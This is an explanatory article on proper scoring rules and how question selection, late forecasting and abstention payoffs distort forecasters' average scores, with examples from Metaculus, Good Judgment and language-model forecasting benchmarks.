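# Choosing questions and declining to answer under proper scoring rules

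## What does a proper scoring rule guarantee, and what does it leave open?

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and the actual outcome into a number. Meteorologists, organisers of forecasting tournaments and, more recently, developers of language models use scoring rules to grade forecasts, because a single forecast of a 70% chance of rain is neither right nor wrong, whether or not it rains. They mostly favour strictly proper rules, under which forecasters get the best expected score only by stating their true beliefs. These rules leave open which questions to answer, so a forecaster who is free to choose can improve their average score considerably by answering only easy ones.

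Suppose two forecasters, Ines and Tom, know the true probability of each event they are asked about and report it honestly. Ines answers 5% to twenty questions about events that each have a 5% chance of happening, and one of them happens. Tom answers 50% to twenty questions about elections that are dead heats, and ten of his candidates win. Under the Brier score, the most common scoring rule, where lower is better, Ines averages 0.0475 and Tom 0.25. The difference comes entirely from the questions, since each would have received the other's score on the other's list.

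### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He complained that older ways of grading forecasts drove forecasters into "playing the system", or writing down something other than what they expected, and he wanted a score that gave them no reason to do so. His version added the squared gaps for "rain" and for "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2. All the Brier figures below use half that score, so they run from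 0 to 1.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 80% scores −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it does not. The best possible score is 0, and a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that happens scores minus infinity. Near 0% and 100%, making a forecast more extreme can lower the score much more than it can raise it. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a large public forecasting platform, gives the example of moving from 99% to 99.9%, which raises the score by 0.009 if the forecaster is right and lowers it by 2.3 if she is wrong.

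Lower is better for the Brier score, and higher is better for the log score. Sign conventions vary across the literature. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), the standard reference on the theory, treats every score as a reward to maximise. Most later work treats scores as losses to minimise, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). The choice of sign doesn't affect whether a rule is proper.

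### Why the honest report is the best one

Let p be the probability that a forecaster believes and r the probability she reports. By her own lights the event happens with probability p, which gives a Brier score of (1 − r)², and fails to happen with probability 1 − p, which gives r². Her expected score is therefore

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

Multiplying out the left side gives p − 2pr + r², and adding and subtracting p² then gives the right side. The report r appears only in the second term on the right, which is a square, so it is zero when r = p and positive for every other report. The expected Brier score is therefore lowest only when r = p, which makes the score strictly proper.

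With a belief of 0.8 the numbers come out as follows. The last column gives the expected log score for comparison.

| Report | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.17 | −0.526 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | −0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.17 | −0.545 |

Under both rules, a report of 0.8 has the best expected score. Reporting either 0.7 or 0.9 worsens the expected Brier score by 0.01, whereas the expected log score worsens more for the overconfident 0.9 than for the underconfident 0.7.

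Plenty of reasonable-looking formulas fail this test. Suppose a forecaster's reward is the probability she gave to what happened, and the question is whether a fair die will land on six. Metaculus calculates that the honest answer of about 17% earns 0.72 on average, while a report of 5% earns 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under the log score, the honest answer does better, averaging −0.45 compared with −0.54 for the exaggerated one.

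### The part of the score that honesty cannot change

The other term, p(1 − p), does not depend on r. It is the truthful expected score, which is the score an honest forecaster expects on a question given her belief about it. It equals 0.25 at a belief of 0.5, 0.16 at 0.8 and 0.0475 at 0.05, and it approaches 0 as the belief approaches 0 or 1. Ines and Tom both reduced the term containing r to zero, so the whole difference between their averages comes from p(1 − p).

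Gneiting and Raftery define the same two quantities for proper scoring rules in general, not just the Brier score: the expected score of an honest report, and a divergence, which is the expected loss from reporting one probability while believing another. An honest forecaster with belief p expects a log score of p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is −0.69 at p = 0.5 and −0.20 at p = 0.05. Under either rule, an honest forecaster expects a better score on the near-certain question.

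A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster a reason to report what she believes, but her belief may still be wrong. In the derivation above, p was the forecaster's belief, so honesty alone was enough to remove the second term. *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons* (2026) derives the same equation with p as the true risk of the event, and the second term then measures every kind of error, including honest mistakes. For example, a forecaster who sincerely believes 0.8 about events that happen 60% of the time expects to score 0.16. She will average 0.28, of which 0.24 comes from the uncertainty of the events and 0.04 from her mistake.

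A forecaster's truthful expected score also depends on how much she has studied the question, because study changes her beliefs. Suppose she gives an event a 50% chance, and a day's reading would move her to either 20% or 80%, with equal probability. Her expected Brier penalty is 0.25 before the reading and 0.16 after it. Proper rules therefore reward research as well as honesty, which is a large part of their appeal. But the room for improvement differs a great deal between questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical test with 50 questions about rare events, each with a 5% chance, and 50 coin-flip questions. A forecaster with perfect foresight about the rare events and no insight into the coin flips averages about 0.125. Another forecaster, who knows only the base rate of the rare events but reduces her penalty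 on the coin-flip questions from 0.25 to 0.15, does better, averaging about 0.1. Perfect foresight about a 5% event reduces the expected penalty by at most 0.0475, because a forecaster who simply says 5% already has an expected penalty of only 0.0475.

A low average can thus come from knowledge or from an easy list, and the average by itself does not separate them.

### A guarantee about one question

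*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) defines a scoring rule for "a single forecaster and a single event" as strictly proper if reporting the true belief p has a higher expected payment than reporting any other number y. This definition compares the scores for different answers but doesn't consider the score for declining to answer, so the guarantee covers only a question that will count whatever the forecaster does.

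The guarantee also holds over a fixed list of such questions. Gneiting and Raftery note that a sum of strictly proper rules is itself strictly proper, so someone who must answer a hundred questions does best to be honest on all of them. Brier had a similar setting in mind, with forecasters stating a chance of rain on every occasion. In his worked example, it rained on three of ten occasions, and the actual forecasts scored 0.095 on the 0 to 1 scale. A forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart would have scored 0.21 by saying 30% each time, or 0.22 by saying 20%. The comparison is fair because all three scores cover the same ten occasions, and no forecaster could skip the doubtful ones.

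When forecasters choose their own questions, their choices change the first terms in the average. The problem is easy to overlook because Ines's true belief is still her best report on each question she answers. But answering a question may no longer help her. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that a forecaster who wants a low average Brier score should skip some questions even when she knows their probabilities exactly.

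Adding a constant to a strictly proper scoring rule leaves it strictly proper, since the constant is the same for every report, but it can change whether a forecaster has reason to answer at all. Suppose an organiser adds up scores instead of averaging them. Under the ordinary Brier score, every imperfect answer adds a penalty, so a forecaster gets the best total by answering nothing. Under 1 minus the Brier score, which *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) uses, every answer adds something between 0 and 1, so the best plan is to answer everything.

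### Choosing, declining and waiting

Forecasters can stay out of a question in several ways, and the differences matter for any remedy. In question selection, each forecaster picks questions from a long list, as Ines and Tom did. Abstention is declining a question that someone has asked, as when a language model replies "I don't know" to a user. With abstention, the organiser can assign a score to the missing answer, and the size of that score affects when a forecaster does better by declining.

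A forecaster may also choose when to answer. On many platforms a forecast stands until its author changes it, and the platform averages the score over time. Waiting until the outcome is nearly clear is then a kind of selection within a single question. Careless time-averaging can even destroy properness itself. Sempere and Lawsen found a case in the rule that Good Judgment Open, another public platform, was using. They took a question with a 10% chance of resolving yes after two weeks, which otherwise resolves no after a year. The platform averaged over the time the question had really been open, so the first two weeks made up the whole score if the answer was yes and only 2/52 of it if the answer was no. For a forecaster who reports r in those weeks and 0 afterwards, the expected score is

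0.1(1 − r)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × r²

and the lowest point is at r ≈ 0.74. Someone who believed 10% did best to say 74%. The Brier score underneath was as proper as ever, but the outcome decided how much weight the early weeks carried. Metaculus avoids this by treating each day as a separate question with a weight fixed in advance: if a question resolves early, the days up to its scheduled close still count, with a score of zero.

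Coverage is the usual measure of how much a forecaster has participated. It generally means the share of questions answered, but on Metaculus it means the share of a question's open time during which the forecaster had a forecast standing. Metaculus' older tournament rules averaged that share over all the questions, so someone who answered half of them at the opening and someone who answered all of them at the halfway point both had 50% coverage. Low coverage doesn't prove that a forecaster is gaming the score. *Handling missing forecasts*, a guide to scoring software, notes that models may have legitimate reasons to cover different targets, but warns that averages over different sets of targets can still mislead.

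### Where the averages are taken

Tournaments are the oldest large-scale case in which forecasters freely choose their questions. In the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, organisers told participants to minimise their average Brier score across the events they chose to forecast. Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *An IRT forecasting model*, report over 4,300 forecasters and more than 300 events, with almost 66% of the possible forecasts missing. They consider it safe to assume that people chose strategically. But even without any strategy, a specialist in a predictable field would get a flattering average.

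Leaderboards for language models later had the same problem. ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares models with human forecasters, first ranked everyone on plain Brier scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that this worked while all of them answered the same questions but broke down once the sets differed. The benchmark now adjusts for difficulty, and its headline figure is a Brier Index, calculated as 100% × (1 − √(average score)). *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, acknowledges in a correction that the index is not strictly proper, though the incentive to misreport becomes very small with hundreds of questions. *The copier line* reports that a model must cover at least 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard, and that the organisers fill in any missing forecast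 as 0.5.

Anyone who uses a scoring rule as a training reward must first decide what reward a missing answer gets. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained an open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, on 7,076 resolved news questions under each of five strictly proper rules. They set the reward for an unreadable answer at least as low as the worst valid forecast could score, so the model could gain nothing by failing to answer. Under the Brier reward, which is the Brier score with its sign flipped, an unreadable answer received −1. Under the log score it received −8, and they limited forecasts so that the worst valid one scored about −6.9. On the 965 test questions, the trained versions left out at most 0.27% of their forecasts.

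## How much can a forecaster gain by choosing what to answer?

A forecaster can beat someone far more skilled by choosing which questions to answer. For example, Nadia is given ten questions, five about events with a 5% chance of happening and five about events with a 50% chance. She knows all ten probabilities and reports them. Her expected Brier score is 0.0475 on each of the first five and 0.25 on each of the others, so she expects to average 0.149 if she answers everything. If she answers only the first five, she expects to average 0.0475, a penalty about two thirds lower, even though her forecasts on those questions are the same.

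Karl is a worse forecaster than Nadia. He believes and reports that the unlikely events have a 15% chance, when they happen 5% of the time. His error adds (0.15 − 0.05)² = 0.01 to each expected score, so he expects 0.0575 on the easy five. If he answers only those while Nadia answers all ten, he can expect to score well ahead of her. Even if he said 36%, he would still expect a better score than hers, at 0.144. The log score also ranks Karl ahead, with an expected −0.25 on his five questions against Nadia's −0.45 on all ten.

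### What one more question does to an average

Suppose a forecaster has an average score of m over n questions and is considering another, on which she expects to score s. Her new average will be (nm + s)/(n + 1), so answering changes it by

(s − m)/(n + 1)

Under the Brier score, Nadia therefore worsens her average by answering any question harder than the average one she has answered, even if she would forecast it better than anyone else or somebody badly needs the forecast. If she has answered the easy five, one coin flip raises her average from 0.0475 to 0.081, and a second raises it to 0.105. The effect is smaller with a long record. After a hundred easy questions, a coin flip adds only 0.002.

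Sempere and Lawsen state the same rule in terms of probabilities. A forecaster whose average score is p(1 − p) should skip every event whose probability lies between p and 1 − p. With an average of 0.16, which is 0.2 × 0.8, she should skip anything between 20% and 80%. They also show that some forecasts make the average worse whatever happens. At an average of 0.16, this is true of any forecast between 40% and 60%, because even the better outcome gives a score above 0.16. In *A complaint about using average Brier scores*, a forum user reports being discouraged from answering highly uncertain questions for this reason.

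The rule also gets stricter as the forecaster follows it, because skipping hard questions lowers her average. Once her average reaches 0.09, she should skip every question to which she assigns a probability between 10% and 90%. If nothing limits how many she skips, she ends up answering only the easiest question on the list, because an average can't be lower than the lowest score in it.

Requiring a minimum number of answers limits what a forecaster can gain by choosing questions, but the forecaster still does best by answering only the easiest questions, up to the minimum. If the organiser of the ten-question contest required eight answers, Nadia would do best to answer the five easy questions and three coin flips, for an expected average score of 0.123.

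Answering only a few questions also gives a forecaster a better chance of topping a leaderboard by luck. Nadia's honest 50% forecasts score exactly 0.25 each, so her average over all ten questions can't be better than 0.126, even if none of the unlikely events happens. Someone who answers just one easy question, with a forecast of 5%, has a 95% chance of scoring 0.0025. When Metaculus tried ranking people by a plain average of scores measured against other forecasters, the "winners" had answered fewer than five questions and been very lucky. With a minimum of 30 questions, the winners had answered between 30 and 40, and when Metaculus raised or lowered the minimum, the top places again went to people just above it.

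### Averages and sums

Adding scores up instead of averaging them changes the incentive completely, and the direction depends on where zero lies. A sum of plain Brier penalties rewards silence, so an organiser who wants people to take part can measure each score from what a 50% forecast would have received. With the Brier score this means awarding 0.25 minus the penalty, and an honest forecaster with belief p then expects

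0.25 − p(1 − p) = (p − 0.5)²

This is zero at a belief of 50% and positive everywhere else, so she never expects to lose by answering.

Metaculus' Baseline score does the same with logarithms. For yes-or-no questions, it is 100 × (log₂ P + 1), where P is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A 50% forecast scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. An 80% forecast scores +68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't, which averages +28 if 80% is the correct probability.

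The table gives Nadia's expected results on the ten questions under several ways of ranking.

| Ranking by | All ten | Easy five only | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score (lower is better) | 0.149 | 0.0475 | Answer only the easiest |
| Sum of Brier scores (lower is better) | 1.49 | 0.24 | Answer nothing |
| Sum of 1 minus the Brier score (higher is better) | 8.51 | 4.76 | Answer everything |
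| Average Baseline score (higher is better) | 35.7 | 71.4 | Answer only the easiest |
| Sum of Baseline scores (higher is better) | 357 | 357 | Answer everything; coin flips add nothing |

The Baseline score appears twice, with opposite results, because its zero point matters only when the organiser adds scores up. Moving the zero point shifts every question's score by the same amount, so it doesn't change how forecasters' averages compare.

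However, a sum of scores measured against a 50% forecast rewards answering more questions. On events with an 80% chance, a forecaster who says 80% expects +28 per question, and a careless one who says 70% expects +24. The careless forecaster can therefore expect a higher total from twelve answers than the better one can from ten. Metaculus ranks one of its leaderboards by this sum, and its *Medals FAQ* describes the resulting medals as a reward for accurate predictions on many questions. As of November 2023, the average Baseline score on Metaculus' yes-or-no questions was +13, so a typical answer raised the forecaster's total.

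Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* described a 2021 dispute over Metaculus' older points system. The bloggers Zvi Mowshowitz and Ross Rheingans-Yoo accepted that the scoring rule was proper but objected to how it rewarded effort. On some questions, forecasters gained points even if they were as wrong as possible, so someone who spent one second on each of a thousand questions could earn more than someone who spent an hour researching one. Anthony Aguirre, a founder of Metaculus, replied that the site becomes more useful as people make more predictions. He added that the best strategy for someone who wanted points without effort was to copy the community forecast, which would leave that forecast unchanged.

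The reply is only partly convincing. Sempere and Lawsen point out that people who copy the community forecast on many questions rarely update, so their old forecasts slow its response to news. One of the two, who was among the top 50 on Metaculus, thought a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying without thought. They also found that at least one person in the top ten had done worse per question than the community forecast. Such a leaderboard reflects how active forecasters are as well as how skilled they are. The people running a platform may want that, but it makes the leaderboard a poor guide to whose forecasts to trust.

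Summing scores does not remove the advantage of easy questions either. Answering the coin flips doesn't lower Nadia's total, but if she has time for only five questions, she earns 357 points from the easy ones and none from the coin flips.

### Why a cleverer rule does not help

No strictly proper scoring rule gives an honest forecaster the same expected score on every question. If one did, forecasters would not care which questions they answered.

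Treat scores as rewards, and let G(p) be the truthful expected score at belief p. For any fixed report r, the expected score is

p × (score if yes) + (1 − p) × (score if no)

which is a straight line when plotted against p. Now take the report 50% and follow its line through the beliefs 20%, 50% and 80%. Because the line is straight, its height at 50% is the average of its heights at 20% and 80%. At 50% the report is honest, so the height there is G(0.5). At 20% and 80% the report is dishonest, and strict properness says that it must earn less than G(0.2) and G(0.8). So G(0.5) is less than the average of G(0.2) and G(0.8). Under the Baseline score, for instance, G is 0 at 50% and +28 at both 20% and 80%.

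The same argument works for any two beliefs and any point between them. G is therefore strictly convex, meaning that between any two points on its graph, it lies below the straight line joining them. A constant function lies on that line, so G cannot be constant.

Conversely, every strictly convex function yields a strictly proper rule. McCarthy published an early version of the theorem in 1956, and the statistician Leonard Savage developed the idea in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery later proved a more general form, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation* treats their version as the complete characterisation.

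An organiser can still choose which questions earn the least. Suppose she rewards forecasters for improving on a fixed forecast of 5% instead of 50%. An honest forecaster who believes an event has probability p then expects to earn (p − 0.05)², so Nadia expects nothing on the easy five and 0.2025 on each coin flip. With a fixed forecast of 27.5%, she expects 0.051 on both kinds of question, but nothing on a question she thinks 27.5% likely and 0.456 on one she thinks 95% likely. The expected reward is a strictly convex function of the forecaster's belief, so changing the fixed forecast can equalise it for at most two beliefs.

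Shrinking the scores doesn't help either. Dividing every Brier score by ten makes the gap between easy and hard questions ten times smaller, but it reduces the penalty for a false report by the same factor. The gap and the penalty both come from the curvature of G. If G were flat, the forecaster would get the same score whatever she reported. An organiser who wants to remove the effect of the questions therefore needs something besides the rule, such as a fixed list, other people's forecasts or an estimate of each question's difficulty. Gneiting and Raftery call scores directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations.

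### Waiting as a choice of question

Most questions get easier as their end approaches, so a forecaster can also improve their average score by starting late. Suppose a question is open for 100 days. For the first 50 days the evidence supports a forecast of 50%, and then news arrives that moves every well-informed person to either 10% or 90%. Nadia forecasts from the start and expects an average score of 0.17. Karl knows as much as Nadia this time but waits until day 51. If the organiser averages only over the days on which Karl had a forecast standing, Karl expects 0.09.

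Convexity explains this result too. A forecaster's belief today is the average of the beliefs she might hold tomorrow. Because G is strictly convex, its average over those beliefs is higher than its value today, as long as some news might change her mind. So under any strictly proper rule, she expects a better score on tomorrow's forecast than on today's. Each day is like a separate question, and the last days are the easiest. In the discussion of *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, a forum post, its author reported an average Brier score of 0.126 for Metaculus' community forecasts over the whole life of the questions. The score was lower (better) when the site judged only the forecasts standing at resolution.

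In *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*, Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020) compare two people forecasting an event over two days. One says 75% on both days, the other says 75% only on the second day, and the event happens. Both receive a Brier score of 0.0625, although the first made the forecast a day earlier. They propose giving the worst possible score, 1, for every day without a forecast. This discourages waiting, but it penalizes a missing day as heavily as complete confidence in the wrong answer. Under equal daily weights, Karl's expected score would rise from 0.09 to 0.545.

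A milder remedy is to score days without a forecast as if the forecaster had said 50%. Karl's expected score is then 0.17, the same as Nadia's, and a forecaster gains by starting as soon as she can do better than chance. Metaculus does this in its Baseline score, where the days before a first forecast count as zero. In its example of a five-day question that resolves yes, someone who says 40% on the second day, 70% on the third and fourth, and 80% on the last earns 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, for an average of +27.

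### Questions that end early

Counting every day creates a difficulty when the outcome decides how many days there are. This was the flaw in Good Judgment Open's rule, under which someone who believed 10% did best to say 74%. In general, suppose a day's forecast carries weight a if the answer turns out to be yes and weight b if it turns out to be no. A forecaster with belief p then does best to report

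pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

This equals p only when a and b are the same, whatever strictly proper rule lies underneath. The distortion can be enormous. If an event has a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question, and cannot happen later, the best first-day report is about 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen print 99.86% for this case, but their own formula gives 88%.)

Metaculus illustrates its solution with Alex, who has a performance review this week. Alex has a 20% chance of failing it and being fired immediately, and otherwise a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. The honest forecast for "Will Alex be fired this year?" is 24% this week and 5% afterwards. A forecaster exploiting the rule says 99% this week and 5% afterwards. The expected Baseline scores for the two strategies are as follows.

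| Averaging period | Honest forecast | 99% in the first week |
|---|---|---|
| Only while the question was really open | +36 | +68 |
| Up to the scheduled close, with zeros after an early end | +56 | +48 |

Without the zeros, exaggerating in the first week raises the expected score for the same reason as at Good Judgment Open, and the formula above puts the best first-week report at about 93%, which would score +70. If the weeks after an early end are scored as zero, the first week counts for 1/52 in every case, and honest reports again have the highest expected score. Metaculus calls adding these zeros "score truncation". Sempere and Lawsen recommend the same thing but describe it as not truncating the participation rate.

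The weights have to be fixed in advance so that each day contributes a strictly proper score multiplied by a constant. The organiser may give some days more weight than others, as long as the weights don't depend on the outcome. The drawback is that a forecaster who was right about an early event receives very few points, which often surprised new Metaculus users. Good Judgment Inc, the company behind Good Judgment Open, told Sempere and Lawsen that it had known about the flaw in its rule. It had raised it with IARPA, the US intelligence research agency that sponsored its original tournament, but other participants voted against a correction.

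Leaderboards can reintroduce the same problem even when each question has a proper score. Metaculus imagines ten five-year questions that each have a 50% chance of resolving yes this week and otherwise resolve no after five years. An optimist says 99% on all ten, and an honest forecaster says 50%. A week later, five have resolved, all of them yes, so the optimist's average Brier score is 0.0001 and the honest forecaster's is 0.25. After five years, the optimist's average is 0.49 and the honest forecaster's is still 0.25. The optimist led early because only the yes questions had resolved, even though neither forecaster skipped any. Metaculus therefore counts each question in the ranking period that contains its scheduled close, even if it resolves early.

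An organiser need not wait so long to score forecasts of when something will happen. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) score each forecast against the event time or the evaluation date, whichever comes first. If the event hasn't happened by the evaluation date, that counts against forecasts of an earlier date. They show that honest forecasts still have the best expected score.

### Do time-weighted scores find better forecasters?

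The largest test of timing is in *Individual foresight* (Schuler, Murmann and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a time-weighted Brier score. The score gives later days more weight, on the reasoning that a mistake is less excusable when the answer has become easier to see. In the linear version, the tenth day counts ten times as much as the first. Days without a forecast get the score of a 50% forecast.

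They first ran simulations with 200 forecasters, ten questions and 90 days, in which they knew each forecaster's true ability. Time-weighted scores, which account for missing days, tracked ability better than the plain Brier score in all sixteen conditions. But more able forecasters tended to start earlier, and when the researchers removed that link, the time-weighted scores lost their advantage. Penalizing late starts therefore helps to identify skill if skilled people tend to start early, and otherwise it adds noise.

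The researchers then analyzed four years of data from the Good Judgment Project, with 414,168 scores for 9,694 forecasters on 498 questions. Their regressions accounted for people answering different questions. The plain Brier score was only moderately related to the scores that dealt with missing days, with regression slopes of 0.63 to 0.69. Among those other scores, the slopes were 0.94 to 1.00. An equally weighted score with 50% filled in for missing days gave almost the same results as the linear time-weighted score, with a slope of 0.99. Nearly all of the change therefore came from counting the missing days rather than from the choice of weights.

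Counting missing days did change some conclusions about forecasters. Probability training and teamwork were associated with slightly better plain Brier scores, but showed no relationship with the scores that counted missing days. The researchers recommend the linear version, mainly because it gave the largest advantage to teams of superforecasters, the people with the best earlier records. This is weak support, since a score that penalises missing days would favour any group of diligent forecasters, even if it measured their judgement no better.

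Schuler and colleagues advise setting the weights before forecasting starts, because forecasters respond to them. The total weight should also be set in advance. If the organiser divided by the weights of only the days a question was open, an early yes would again inflate the weight of the early days. Linear weights also penalise a late start less than equal weights do. On a 100-day question, someone who skips the first 50 days misses only about a quarter of the total weight.

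## What happens to honesty when declining earns a fixed score?

A forecaster who can decline a question for a fixed score still does best by reporting honestly whenever she answers. But she answers only when she expects to score more than the fixed amount, so the evaluator learns less about her beliefs.

The fixed score is the abstention payoff, or c for short. Organisers who treat a missing day as a 50% forecast already use one, because a 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. They could also choose a more generous one. Suppose the reward is 1 minus the Brier score, so that higher is better, and declining earns 0.84. If an honest forecaster answers, she expects

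G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p)

where p is her belief. Nadia, with her five 5% events and five coin flips, expects 0.9525 on each unlikely event, so she answers those. On a coin flip she expects only 0.75, so she declines and takes 0.84. At a belief of exactly 20% or 80% the two choices are worth the same, and anywhere in between she does better to decline. Over the ten questions she expects 8.96 points, compared with 8.51 if she had to answer them all.

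### Why honest answers are still the best answers

The fixed score for declining, c, doesn't affect the score of someone who answers, so the honest answer still has the highest expected score of any answer, G(p). A forecaster can therefore get the best expected score available, the larger of G(p) and c, without making a false report. For example, if Nadia believes 70% and declining earns 0.84, she expects 0.79 from reporting 70% and 0.75 from reporting 90%, so she does best by declining.

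The earlier graph, with a straight line for each fixed report, leads to the same conclusion. Declining adds a flat line at height c. To get the best score, a forecaster picks the highest line at her belief. The upper edge of a set of straight lines is always convex, so the larger of G(p) and c is convex too, as a proper rule requires. In *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, Frongillo and Kash (2012) use this property of straight lines to build a general theory of truthful reporting that covers auctions as well as forecasts.

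*Informational Substitutes* (2017) explains that a strictly proper rule also needs a graph with no straight stretches. With c = 0.84, however, the graph is flat between 20% and 80%. Beliefs of 30%, 50% and 70% all lead to the same report, "no answer", and Frongillo and Kash show that the graph has to be flat wherever different beliefs share a best report. Below 20% and above 80%, the rule is as strict as before.

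Filling in a forecast for a missing answer has a different effect from giving a generous fixed score c. If the organiser fills in 30%, declining earns the same score as answering 30%. Someone who declines therefore expects a worse score than she would get by answering honestly, unless she believes 30%.

### What the evaluator no longer hears

G(p) can also be written as 0.75 + (p − 0.5)², so a forecaster declines when her belief is within √(c − 0.75) of 50%, a range that widens as c rises.

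| Abstention payoff c | Nadia declines at beliefs between | Her expected total on the ten questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | (never gains by declining) | 8.51 |
| 0.76 | 40% and 60% | 8.56 |
| 0.79 | 30% and 70% | 8.71 |
| 0.84 | 20% and 80% | 8.96 |
| 0.91 | 10% and 90% | 9.31 |
| 1 | 0% and 100% | 10 |

Even the first small increase in c, from 0.75 to 0.76, leaves a fifth of all possible beliefs unreported. Nadia's total also rises down the table even though her knowledge stays the same, so totals from contests with different values of c aren't comparable.

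The two ways of summing Brier scores in Nadia's original contest are the extreme cases. Summing the penalties is the same as setting c = 1, and summing 1 minus the Brier score is the same as setting c = 0.

Someone who needs to act on the forecasts may badly need the ones that are withheld. If a wedding planner would hire a marquee for any chance of rain above 40%, forecasts of 25% and 75% would lead her to opposite decisions, but with c = 0.84 she gets no answer in either case. The evaluator also can't check how good the forecaster's judgement is in the range where the forecaster declines.

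*Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) studies this last problem for image-recognition services. In its example, a company offers a free version that declines some images and a paid version that answers everything, and a customer wants to use the free version to judge the paid one. If the free version always declines certain images, testing it can't show how well the paid version would do on them. The customer can estimate the paid version's performance only if the free version has some chance of answering each image.

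A forecaster who follows a fixed cutoff always declines the same kinds of question, so her evaluator never sees her forecasts on them. One remedy is to make her answer a random tenth of the questions she declines, and to score those answers in the usual way. If c is the fixed score for declining and G(p) is her expected score for honestly reporting a probability p, declining now has an expected value of 0.9c + 0.1G(p). This is more than G(p) exactly when c is more than G(p), so her cutoff doesn't change, and the evaluator gets some honest forecasts on questions she would otherwise leave unanswered.

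A high c also weakens the incentive to do research. If declining earns 0.84, a forecaster gains nothing from a day's reading that would move her from 50% to either 20% or 80%. Reading that would move her to 10% or 90% would raise her expected score by only 0.07, instead of the 0.16 she would gain if she couldn't decline.

### Paying only people who know something

Sometimes the organiser wants uninformed people to decline. In *Only Valuable Experts Can Be Valued*, Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues (2011) consider Alice, who wants to hire Bob as an expert but doesn't know whether he knows more than she does. She wants a contract that Bob will accept if he is informed and turn down if he isn't.

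Suppose Alice believes an event has a 30% chance, and she pays Bob according to how much his Brier score improves on hers. If Bob believes the probability is p, he expects to earn (p − 0.3)². He could instead earn 0.01 on the same scale by doing something else. If he knows only what Alice knows, he also believes 30%, expects to earn nothing from the contract, and declines it. If he believes 50%, he expects to earn 0.04 and accepts. He declines when his belief is between 20% and 40%, so the silent region is now centered on Alice's belief.

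Because G is convex, the beliefs at which Bob declines under such a contract always form a single unbroken range. Alice therefore can't design a proper rule under which he answers at 50% but declines at both 40% and 60%. If 30% is in that range, Bob also declines when he has studied the matter carefully and concluded that 30% is right, although Alice might have liked to know that.

### When answers are simply right or wrong

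Exams and many tests of language models mark each answer right or wrong and don't ask for a probability. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points, and declining earns 0. Someone with a chance u of being right expects

u − L(1 − u) = (1 + L)u − L

from answering. This is more than 0 only if

u > L/(1 + L)

which is the answer threshold.

| Penalty L | Answer threshold | Expected score when 60% sure | Expected score when 80% sure |
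|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3 | −1 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, any guess with a chance of being right scores better on average than declining. With a penalty of 3, someone who is 60% sure should decline and someone who is 80% sure should answer.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, call L/(1 + L) Chow's threshold, after C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that recognise printed characters. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) described the best rule for when such a machine should reject an input. Educational testers were working on similar problems, and Massengill and Shuford (1966), in *A Logical Analysis of Guessing*, derived test-taking strategies for six ways of scoring an exam. Chow's rule is now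 usually stated in terms of losses. In the version that Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) give in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, the system declines whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from declining. If an error loses 1 point and declining loses 0.25, the system should answer when its chance of error is below 25%, which is also the cutoff when the penalty is 3.

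An evaluator can also start from the threshold. To make people answer only above a probability t, she sets the penalty at t/(1 − t). Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose writing the threshold and the penalty into the instructions for each test question. (They print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would set the threshold at 67%.)

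Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, uses an equivalent version in which a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and declining earns t. The expected payoff from answering is then u, the probability of being correct, so the threshold for answering is t. Adding the same number to all three payoffs, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the best decision. But Moon found that small open models barely responded to the stated threshold.

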